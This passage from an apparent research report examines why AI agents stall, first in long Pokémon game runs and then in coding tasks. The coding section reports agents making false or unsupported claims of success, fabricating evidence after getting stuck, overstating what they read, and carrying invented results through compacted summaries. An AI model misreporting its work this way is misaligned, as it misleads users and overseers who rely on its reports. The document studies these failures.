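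Giving up set models back even further when they used Dig. Viewers came to dread the move because earlier Claude models would get confused in a cave, dig themselves out, and find all the puzzles reset when they returned. Their memory was poor, so they took a long time to redo what they had already solved. Opus 4.7 played without Dig, but one viewer thinks the move would only have delayed it somewhat in Victory Road, since it had written down the solutions.

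Agents also give up too early outside games. *Agon* (2026) reports that its automated research system dropped an idea after one negative result, although a first experiment often fails because of a small programming error. This is the developers' own observation, and the paper gives no count. Agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had the opposite fault of committing to unpromising approaches too quickly.

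More exploration can also lower performance. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored an environment before receiving a task. If their exploration was shallow or repetitive, the information they gathered could make them less successful than if they had started the task right away.

### What a rule for giving up has to weigh

Biologists have a standard answer to the related problem of when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. Under the marginal value theorem, which Charnov published in 1976, the animal should leave when the rate at which it finds food drops below the average for the whole environment (*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, 2022). The average includes travel time, so the animal should stay longer when patches are far apart.

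An agent looking for a key finds nothing until it finds the key, so it has to compare chances of success instead of rates. Here is an invented example. An agent can search either of two caves, and finding something in either one is equally good. In the first cave, its chance of success is 30% in the first hour, 20% in the second if the first fails, then 12% and 7%. In the other cave, it would have a 25% chance in the first hour, but walking there takes an hour. Over the next two hours, its chances are:

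| Hours already spent without success | If it stays | If it walks to the other cave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |

It should leave after two hours. If the other cave were next door, it should leave after one, because its chance in the next hour would be 25% there and 20% where it is.

In Pokémon, the two caves in the example would usually not be equally good, because the player has to get through most obstacles eventually. Leaving one only postpones it, which helps only if something will be different when the agent returns. For instance, it might have a key item or a stronger team, or have dropped the wrong plan that was holding it back. Opus 4.5 gained something of this kind by leaving Erika's gym, but Opus 4.7 gained nothing by fetching Flash. The agent also has to consider what it would lose by leaving. If it has good notes on a search, it loses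 little more than the time spent on the trip, but if it leaves a half-solved boulder puzzle, it loses its progress.

A long effort can be worth continuing if there are signs of progress. After Gemini lost to Misty, the gym leader in Cerulean City, it spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which are both strong against her Pokémon, and then beat her. The two gained about 25 levels in total during the training, a sign that the method was working. Opus 4.5 had no such sign of progress during its four days at the gym.

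The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance that the next attempt will succeed. An agent with a false belief will overestimate it, and one that has forgotten its earlier attempts will return to the estimate it made in the first hour. A harness can help by showing the agent how many steps have passed since it last made real progress and which options it has not tried.

Telling an agent what to do is less promising. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), a separate model monitored agents working on a computer's command line and judged whether each should continue, gather information, recover from a failing approach or abandon the task. One version used Jev, the decision model from the *Pokémon Red* run, and another used a small language model. Both versions made the agents' work more expensive without making it more successful.

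## How much of a stall comes from vision, the harness or the model

When an agent walks past the item it needs, it may not have seen the item, the harness may have labeled it vaguely, or the model may have noticed it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Four comparisons could separate these causes:

- Run the same model in a different harness. If the stall goes away, the first harness was at least part of the problem.
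- Run a different model in the same harness. If only one of them gets stuck, the difference lies in the models.
- Describe the game in text instead of pixels. If the model still gets stuck, poor vision can't be the whole explanation.
- Choose a game the model has not read about. If it does much worse, it was probably relying on walkthroughs in its training data.

Researchers and hobbyists have tried versions of all four, but mostly over the first hours of a game or while changing several things at once. The results don't support a fixed split, such as half vision and half reasoning, because one weakness often causes a stall only in combination with another.

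### Victory Road

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck on the boulder puzzles in this cave, where pushing a boulder onto a floor switch opens a barrier. A first-time player does not know what a switch looks like. Opus 4.6 stayed in the cave for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles have more possible boulder positions, and Opus 4.6 became less confident that there was a switch.

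Viewers disagree about whether the models could see the switches. One says that Opus 4.6, at least, saw them but dismissed them as decoration. According to this viewer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it should find the right tile before moving the boulder, but then a ladder or another path distracted it, and it went back to trying random positions or bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

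For Opus 4.6, the second account seems closer to the truth. It sometimes wrote that the odd tile might be a switch, then pushed a boulder onto it on purpose. Its note on what switches look like also helped, even though its vision hadn't changed. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is weaker, since the viewer only vaguely remembers it noticing the tile. Visual memory probably mattered too. By this point in the game, a person knows what items look like and can see at a glance that the tile isn't one, but Opus 4.6 could not.

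An invented calculation shows why it is hard to say how much each weakness contributed. Suppose the agent has to notice the switch and also realize that the boulder belongs on it:

| Model | Notices the switch | Realizes what it is for | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| With better vision | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| With better reasoning | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| With both | 90% | 50% | 45% |

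Better vision adds 7 percentage points if it comes before better reasoning and 35 if it comes after, so someone who sees only the last improvement will give it most of the credit.

### What changed with Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game in May 2026, which viewers mainly credit to its better vision. It could also see the trees that Cut removes, but it did not always realize that it could cut them. It still misread some things, such as a door in Silph Co. that it mistook for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the Card Key on its first visit.

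But David Hershey had also changed the harness. Besides the longer button sequences and the tool for saving screenshots, Claude could now zoom in on part of the screen and press A repeatedly in conversations and menus. Hershey had also recently removed the second copy of Claude that criticized the play, some hints about reading the screen, and some general advice in the prompt. The harness had limited button presses and memory files to prevent mistakes, and he had lifted those limits too.

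One viewer thinks the repeated presses mattered more than the zoom tool to Opus 4.7's success in Victory Road. Random battles keep interrupting the player in the cave, and Opus 4.7 could now run away from them in fewer steps, which left more of its context window for the puzzle. The zoom tool doesn't explain the success, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it.

The obvious test is to run Opus 4.6 in the new harness. Two commenters asked whether anyone had done this, and nobody could cite such a run.

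Step counts can be distorted when one model presses more buttons per step than another. Suppose an older model takes 300 steps with two presses each and a newer one takes 150 steps with five. The newer model takes half as many steps but presses 750 buttons instead of 600. Counting presses would fix this, but it would hide a real improvement, since a model must predict the game well to plan five presses without seeing the screen between them.

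### Text instead of pixels

In 2025, *Research Notes*, written by a hobbyist, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 increasing help with reading the screen. The harness drew red squares on tiles the character could not enter and cyan squares on tiles it could. The models evidently could not tell where they could walk without the squares. The squares helped, but the models still sometimes mistook open ground for a building and looked for its door.

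The harness also gave the models a text label from the game's memory for the town or route they were in. The models often disputed this label until the prompt included an instruction to trust it absolutely. Poor vision can't explain this, because the label was text. Replacing the screenshot with a map of obstacles from the game's memory didn't help much either, because the models still couldn't turn it into a usable map for navigation.

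These were informal trials with old models, but the *Theory of Space* experiment supports the same conclusion. Switching from images to text removed only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's failed map checks. Nobody seems to have had one model play a whole Pokémon game with images and again with text.

### Several models in one harness

All three models in *Research Notes* had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. They usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, confident that it was the staircase, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions. On one of several tries, o3 saw the real staircase and went directly to it, which the other two never did.

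But o3 did not become the best player. It once recorded the wrong coordinates for the Poké Balls that hold the player's first Pokémon, and it kept searching the wrong spot for hundreds of actions although the screen showed nothing there. It spent another 800 actions, costing about $100, mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center. Claude had worse vision but was better at noticing when its own earlier claims made no sense. The author concluded that Gemini might not be meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness, except that it could see one tree that Claude could not.

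The PokéAgent Challenge (Karten and colleagues) compared five newer models in the same harness, playing *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym. The harness included a pathfinder, and a main agent could call on other copies of the model for battles, puzzles and reviewing its own play. Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so times varied about threefold even with the same model and harness.

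Some of the difference between models comes from how fast they think rather than from stalls. The game kept running while the models were thinking, so a slow model lost time even if it made good decisions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro even though it needed more actions.

Karten and colleagues also describe typical failures for each family of models:

- Claude models follow false information in their context for long periods.
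- Gemini models switch back and forth between conflicting goals.
- GPT models stick to a poor plan for hours or days.
- Qwen models get caught up in calculations during battles and can't decide.

The list has no counts, and its boundaries are unclear. Opus 4.5 also kept to a poor plan for days at Erika's gym, and Gemini spent hours looking for the Tea because of a false belief.

In late 2025, Joel Zhang ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro side by side in *Pokémon Crystal* on his stream. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat Red, the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four.

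Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Harness* that Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap grew much larger at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits as dangerous, but after running out of safer ideas, it stepped into one and soon got through the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on a series of wrong assumptions and used 16,403 turns before it earned its next badge.

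Both models must have noticed the pits, since they reasoned about them, so this part of the race depended more on reasoning than on vision. But each model had only one run, and the harnesses diverged during play because this version let each model write its own tools and helper agents. The race is therefore a fair test of the models with the tools they build, but not of how they play with equal tools.

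### One model in several harnesses

Zhang's two runs of *Pokémon Blue* with Gemini 2.5 Pro don't isolate the effect of the harness. The second took half as long as the first, but he kept changing the harness during the first run, and *Gemini Plays Pokemon* shows that the second used a newer version of the model. Zhang also gave Gemini at least one direct hint in the first run. In a statement quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he said he told it to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the Lift Key, because of a bug in the game.

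By early 2026, Gemini had finished *Blue* in a harness comparable to Claude's. It no longer had the text map that fills in during play or the ready-made helpers for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. A newer model can apparently build for itself some of the extensive help that an earlier one needed.

Six of the 22 teams with valid entries in the PokéAgent competition finished all 15 milestones. A team called Deepest took 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was faster than the organizers' average with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Deepest's harness gave the agent a guidebook for each milestone and pictures of the buildings it had to find, but no hidden map data. Good directions can therefore make an older model faster than a newer one that lacks them. The winning entry took 40 minutes. Its designers had a language model write scripts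 for parts of the route, then trained a neural network on those scripts and improved it by reinforcement learning, so no language model had to reason about each move.

#### A harness that repairs itself

Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could do Zhang's work of improving the harness during a run. They started from a minimal harness, which supplied the screen, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model, the refiner, read the recent record of play and looked for signs of failure: navigation loops, failed tool calls, goals without progress and missed chances to explore. It then made four kinds of changes:

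1. It rewrote the agent's instructions to address the failures.
2. It added, corrected or deleted helper agents.
3. It turned successful sequences into reusable programs and repaired programs that had produced errors.
4. It filled gaps in the memory, updated old entries and lowered the priority of areas the agent had left behind.

The game continued from the same point after each round of changes. The researchers tested three versions of Gemini on *Emerald*, up to the third gym, which they divided into 31 milestones. The table shows the typical share of milestones reached and the cost of a run:

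| Model | Minimal harness | Harness with the refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with the tools and memory of an earlier run |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% at similar or higher cost |

For Pro, the refiner cut the cost by about 40% and changed progress by less than one milestone. Flash gained little, and its other results with the refiner varied widely. Flash-Lite did worse in every version. It had to write the tools as well as use them well, and a bad tool or instruction from the refiner stays in the harness for later steps. Because a harness can help one model and hurt another, its effect can only be measured for a specific model.

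Pro did surprisingly well with the minimal harness. Earlier in 2026, Karten and colleagues had reported that leading models made effectively no progress in *Emerald* without a sophisticated harness. The two results are compatible, since the later test used a newer model, a text map and a game that paused while the model was thinking. But they suggest that how much help a model needs can shrink quickly.

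Most of the savings came from pathfinding programs. The agent's routes were at first nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route, but the excess fell below 10% early in the run. The refiner thus made up for weak spatial reasoning by moving pathfinding into ordinary software. The agent made less use of the refiner's other output, never calling most of the saved programs or reading most of the memory entries.

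The results for *Pokémon Red* are less clear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the main text, runs that inherited an earlier run's tools and kept refining them were more efficient at every milestone than runs that started from nothing. But in an appendix, the runs with inherited tools are described as falling behind, and eventually doing worse than the minimal harness, after the agent stopped using most of the helper agents it had inherited and relied on new ones it had not yet debugged.

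Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026), in a blog post also called *Continual Harness*, tried the system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that hide their rules from the player. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games in their own harness and in Hermes, a general-purpose harness that also lets an agent save programs and notes:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
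| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, compared with a person | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but scored lower because the score rewards efficiency. With Continual Harness, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved programs. With Hermes, the agent kept writing similar programs from scratch and almost never saved one.

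Part of the gap comes from the stopping rules. A game in Continual Harness ended if the agent used more than five times as many actions on a level as a person, so a level that took 15 times as many could never count as completed. Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions, which also raised its cost. The higher score is still good evidence that the harness matters for one model, though each game was run only once. For this test, Feng and colleagues also added a confidence rating to each memory entry, from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). They say misleading evidence remains a problem for the refiner.

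#### A loop with several causes

In August 2025, Gemini spent 1,003 turns in a menu while playing *Yellow Legacy*, a modified version of *Pokémon Yellow*. It was trying to use the move Fly to reach the Power Plant, which is not a Fly destination. It had written a small program to operate the menu, but the harness would run the program only if Gemini entered "tool" where it normally named a button. Gemini entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down and ignored the program. Gemini recorded that its program was working and repeated the same output 842 times.

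The loop lasted about three and a half hours, during which Gemini wrote that it was testing its assumptions and watching for confirmation bias. The loop ended when Gemini noticed that the cursor was back at Lavender Town, where it had started, and concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list. The list has only about a dozen places, so the cursor had probably passed Lavender Town many times already.

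Gemini's false belief about Fly started the loop, and a strict output format in the harness kept the program from running. An error message would probably have fixed the format problem within a few turns. But Gemini also ignored the town names that the screen displayed as the cursor reached each town. Karten, Zhang and colleagues add that Gemini mostly wrote new tools in the first 50 to 200 turns at an obstacle and stopped after about 500, when it most needed a new approach.

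### What the model already knows about the game

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 beat *Pokémon FireRed* in 2026 from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or other data from the game. Anthropic did not publish the code, the number of attempts or the cost. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* therefore uses its own, similar harness. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it summarized the history. The game was a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, and it kept running while the model was thinking.

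Fable 5 won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This was a single run covering one badge, so it supports the claim about vision but doesn't show that the model would get through the later dungeons.

The logs also show that Fable 5 had detailed knowledge of the game in advance. On turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch Oak's Parcel, an item it did not receive until turn 219. Later it recognized an ordinary trainer from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. The prompt had told it not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon. Fable 5 did check what it recalled against the screen, but the instruction could not remove its knowledge of the plot.

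The blogger then ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Crystal*. In 763 turns, with several restarts, the model never got past Route 29, the first route in the game. The blogger thinks Fable 5 remembered *Crystal* less precisely than *FireRed*. That is plausible, but the games also differ in graphics and maps, and a single awkward row of ledges can stop an agent for reasons unrelated to memory.

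*The Brave Wanderer* (2026), by the same blogger, describes a better test. Fable 5 played *Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026, for which the model had almost certainly read no guide. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns:

| | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
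| Mentions of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Share of repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

On these estimates, the model made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game. The share of repeated screens hardly rose, so going in circles doesn't fully explain the drop. The model also lacked a sense of where to go. On turn 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, identified it as one, and walked on. On turn 1,570, it noted that a character in the Pokémon Center wanted something, but it went back to its base. Shortly before the end, it was still guessing where the building was.

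Knowledge of walkthroughs probably explains a good part of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. The blogger points out that the fan-made game starts in a much harder maze. The game was also not completely new to Fable 5, because it reuses a warehouse from *FireRed*, and the model remembered that the original had doors with passwords. The blogger plans to run a cleaner test on a version of *FireRed* with a rearranged map, where an agent that trusted its memory would get lost as Gemini did with the Tea.

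The harness for these runs also includes an instruction to treat notes as guesses that may need retesting. The blogger added it after an early test in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and trusted the note for more than 1,800 turns, although it could have moved. Fable 5 had the instruction from the start, so its runs can't show whether it would have avoided the problem without it.

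### What still goes wrong with the newest models

Fable 5's complete run of *FireRed* took just over 50 hours, so it had no weeks-long stall like the ones in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. In the fan-made game, it still stalled in familiar ways, but for less time. It lost track of a building it had seen, went in and out of the same rooms, and kept stepping onto the same tile at the water's edge, which brought up the same question about surfing. It learned from some of this, and later noted that a repeated line of dialogue meant it should try another way. It also kept a list of dead ends.

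*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares newer models on *Pokémon Blue*, again only to the first badge. It counts frames, the individual images the game produces, of which there are about 60 per second:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

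A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck around when the player receives the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia of Pokémon, and never reached Route 2. The other three made steady enough progress that a long stall is unlikely, although Grok 4.6 took three times as long as Opus 5. But the first badge comes before Mt. Moon, so none of these runs reached the places where earlier models lost days or weeks.

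## Long software tasks

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in the same kind of cycle as a Pokémon agent, but they read files and command output, and respond with edits or further commands. When an agent treats the task as finished, it usually writes a short report on its work.

Software tasks lack several of the things that make Pokémon hard. Code, commands and their output are all text, so weak vision rarely matters. A command that fails usually prints an error message, whereas a Pokémon agent whose character has bumped into a tree only gets another screenshot. Version control software such as Git stores earlier states of a project, so the agent can see exactly what it has changed and undo it. Most projects also have tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A failing test is an external check because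 it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 had no such check when it walked past the Card Key.

All four patterns appear in coding agents anyway, though the stalls that researchers have documented are much shorter.

### How a failed run unfolds

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed counts. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 runs failed. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked them against the full record.

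The researchers marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error, which led to the failure, typically came at step 7. Lock-in, after which the agent never recovered, came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything. It also prints nothing when it works, so GPT-5 took this as success. It then built every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository in that folder.

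Lock-in sounds final, but it only means that the agent did not recover in that run. GPT-5 could still have moved its pages to the right folder, so some of these runs probably fit the definition of a stall. They are short ones, since the median failed run had 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
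|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first two activities account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps.

### Repeated edits and commands

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, describe the coding equivalent of a navigation loop. An agent keeps editing the same piece of code, making only trivial changes such as renaming a variable, while the bug remains. The researchers examined 150 problems that at least one of three tools, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to solve. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. At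 least two people read the record of each case, and the team found 342 failures in total.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 342 were loops of this kind. For the two tools that worked as agents, about half of the unsolved problems included a failure in testing and revising the fix, but that category also covers misread test results and broken test setups. For OpenHands, one of the two agents, this stage accounted for 27% of failures on easy problems and 64% on hard ones.

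*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measured repetition more directly, in 500 runs on programming tasks from a collection called SWE-smith. The 123 failed runs went through the editing loop 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 times for the successful runs. The editing tool also returned errors 31% of the time in failed runs and 12% in successful ones, which suggests that the agents were retrying edits that did not work.

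However, good programmers also edit, test and edit again. MAST, a widely used list of agent failures that UC Berkeley researchers compiled from multi-agent systems, includes "step repetition", in which an agent redoes earlier steps without making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents that carry out investigations and found that step repetition was the most common fault for every model. But with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

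Run length is no better as a sign of a loop. Liu and colleagues found that 80% of OpenHands' successful runs ended within 25 rounds, while 80% of its failed runs ended within 54. Hard problems take longer and fail more often, so this difference can arise without loops. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that longer runs can look better or worse depending on whether the comparison controls for the agent or for task difficulty. The same paper describes one clear case in which GPT-4 found the right file, edited it many times, produced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

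### Keeping a wrong diagnosis

The most common cause of failure on Terminal-Bench was a false assumption about the task or the computer that the agent did not check. Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7% of decisive errors to such assumptions, 24.0% to missing knowledge, and 14.9% to neglecting a stated requirement. Only 4.4% came from misreading output, and 4.1% from continuing despite contrary evidence. These figures describe how the failures began, so they don't show how often an agent kept its assumption after a test had failed.

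An error message can support a wrong belief. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands as the administrator. It got an error message because the computer could not find `sudo`. Gemini then entered two commands on one line, the first to create the folder without `sudo` and the second to create a user group with `sudo`, and got the same message.

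Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and it eventually built everything elsewhere. But it had joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first, which created the folder, succeeded. The `sudo` error came from the second command, so it was evidence that the folder now existed. The files Gemini made later also belonged to the administrator account, so it had the necessary permission all along.

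Liu and colleagues found similar mistakes in bug fixing. In one case, a program crashed because a function received an empty list. The agent changed that function when it should have changed the code that passed it the list. Agents also misread test results, sometimes concluding that a fix had worked although the output had not changed.

Visible errors helped only when agents acted on them. Zhao and colleagues found visible errors in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with visible errors, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because responses in failed runs count only up to lock-in, which often comes soon after the decisive error, while responses in successful runs count until the end.

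In everyday use, wrong diagnoses are common enough that developers complain about them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. It found 16,118 episodes, and in 11.56% of them the agent misread the code or the state of the system. The count excludes errors that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment, and it doesn't distinguish brief mistakes from ones the agent kept making.

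### Sticking to one fix

An agent that makes the same useless edit ten times is both looping and fixated on one method, so the 15% of failed runs in which agents repeated the same approach could count as either failure. The two are easier to tell apart in Pokémon, where an agent can walk in circles while trying several ideas.

Liu and colleagues blame flawed reasoning for about 65% of the failures they studied, and they say it often involves persisting with a failed plan. But the 65% also includes cases where an agent chose a file because its name matched a word in the bug report, so persistence accounts for only part of the figure. Some agents did the opposite and jumped to an unrelated approach after one failed attempt, which left half-finished changes in different parts of the code.

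To break such deadlocks, the researchers added a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reviewer. The main agent had to consult it before exploring the code and before writing a fix, and the reviewer also checked the record every 25 rounds. This system solved 24 of 108 problems that OpenHands had failed to solve. OpenHands with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 solved seven of the 108.

In one case the main agent planned to pass security settings to a database program in the command. The reviewer pointed out that the program reads them from environment variables, which are set outside the command. Both agents were the same model, so the main agent could presumably have produced this fact too if prompted to question its plan. Similarly, Gemini's pathfinder solved a maze in which the main agent had got stuck.

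The 24 solutions probably overstate the benefit of the reviewer. The original agent might have solved a few of the problems by luck on a second attempt, and the study doesn't report how many. The reviewer's instructions also listed the types of failure the researchers had found in a sample that included these problems.

A simpler remedy is to limit how long an agent spends on a recovery attempt. Successful attempts on Terminal-Bench took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, so Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping once an attempt exceeds the usual length. This would save a lot of wasted work but also cut off some slow attempts that would have succeeded.

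### False reports of success

False claims about finished work are the best-documented pattern in coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from a random sample of real sessions with the record of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. One author labeled the reports and another verified the labels.

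In one session, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent changed the code and, without checking the result, wrote that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent found that its new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

Of 339 claims in a separate collection that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated success. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with such a claim. Claims of this kind also made up 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. Their share grew over time while complaints overall became less frequent, so other kinds of error may have declined faster.

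Some false reports result from getting stuck. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the agent made up evidence of success in 26% of failures. In 84% of those cases, it began doing so at or after lock-in, when the user most needed an accurate report.

Newer models still do this. *AgentSWE* (2026) had models build and improve other agents, and it found nine final reports that the record contradicted. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on two test cases, but it had never run the final version. All nine reports claimed that the task was complete, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was false.

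Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

Some coding agents commonly run tests before reporting on their work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents multi-stage tasks. Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 stages where the author could check. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across the four agents, including one by Codex.

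### The killed process

A false report can do more harm when another agent inherits it. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), published in July 2026, describes how this happened in Claude Code. The author had asked it to run a script that sent a series of queries to an online service and was meant to save the answers in a file:

1. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared on the screen.
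2. The system stopped the script because it had run for too long. The script returned exit code 143, which marks a process that received an order to stop. It had not yet saved anything.
3. Claude Code compacted the session. Its summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and included their results.
4. A new session, which used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7, read the summary and treated the results as confirmed. A separate Claude chat did the same when the author mentioned them.
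5. The author opened the file and found 11 attempts, all of which had failed.

The paper attributes this to confusing observing a result with saving it. The summary kept the results but dropped the exit code, much as the agent in the mansion example dropped the word "probably" from its note. The paper recommends recording exit codes in summaries and checking files before calling a result confirmed.

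The paper mentions four failures over two days, but only this one involves a compaction summary. In the others, Claude described a database process as working although it had been failing silently for twenty days, treated a lookup function as applied although nothing had run it, and presented an outdated list of files as current. The claim about compaction therefore rests on one case from one user. The paper includes instructions for reproducing the failure but no results from doing so.

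It is also unclear how 11 failed attempts got into the file if the system stopped the script before it could save anything. Perhaps another run wrote them. In that case, A1 and A2 may have returned real answers that were then lost, and the paper's claim that the summary "fabricated" results would be too strong. The summary would still have misled the next session about what the file contained.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) supports the basic mechanism with a controlled experiment that made tools fail while agents worked on 30 tasks. In 6% to 26% of the affected runs, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The rate reached 38% when the tool returned part of the data, but agents mostly admitted failure when the tool simply refused the request. A script that prints two results and then stops returns partial data in much the same way.

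### Compaction in larger samples

Other studies have traced failures to summaries more systematically. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 35 failed runs of agents that worked from compacted histories. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in the earlier output and 3 contradicted it. The runs came from only ten scenarios. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't show how often agents succeed despite an unsupported entry.

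Sometimes a summary changes an instruction. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed, which gave it a quick warning.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that an agent had solved without compaction and tested whether agents could finish them from a compacted history. Agents succeeded 68.5% of the time when the best of the tested models wrote the summaries. Some of the failures would probably have happened without compaction, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. Within each type of task, the amount of history compacted made almost no difference to the success rate, so what the summary preserved seems to matter more than how much it had to cover.

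Compaction may do less damage in software than elsewhere. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four 2026 models on three benchmarks of long tasks. None of the methods, including one that saved the full history to a file, consistently did better than letting the model write its own summary. This may be because a coding agent can reread much of what it needs in the project's files. *CompAct-Bench* also suggests that compaction does less damage in software, since its four best summary writers all failed on the same 7.3% of coding tasks, compared with 32.0% of tasks in a category called Workspace.

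### A bug that kept coming back

In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a bug that Claude introduced repeatedly while building his concert app. A background program was supposed to check every minute whether a show had started and, if so, mark it as live. The code expected a date such as "2026-03-21", but the database software returned "2026-03-21T00:00:00Z". Every check failed, and the program logged the error and kept running. The feature did nothing for a day before anyone noticed.

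After an emergency fix, Claude repeated the mistake in a similar function that marked shows as finished, and the same change removed the fix from the first function. The next repair properly corrected only the new function, so the first one failed silently again, and Meiklejohn noticed after two days without automatic updates. This time the repair included four tests that put a show into a real database, ran the function, and checked that the show's status had changed.

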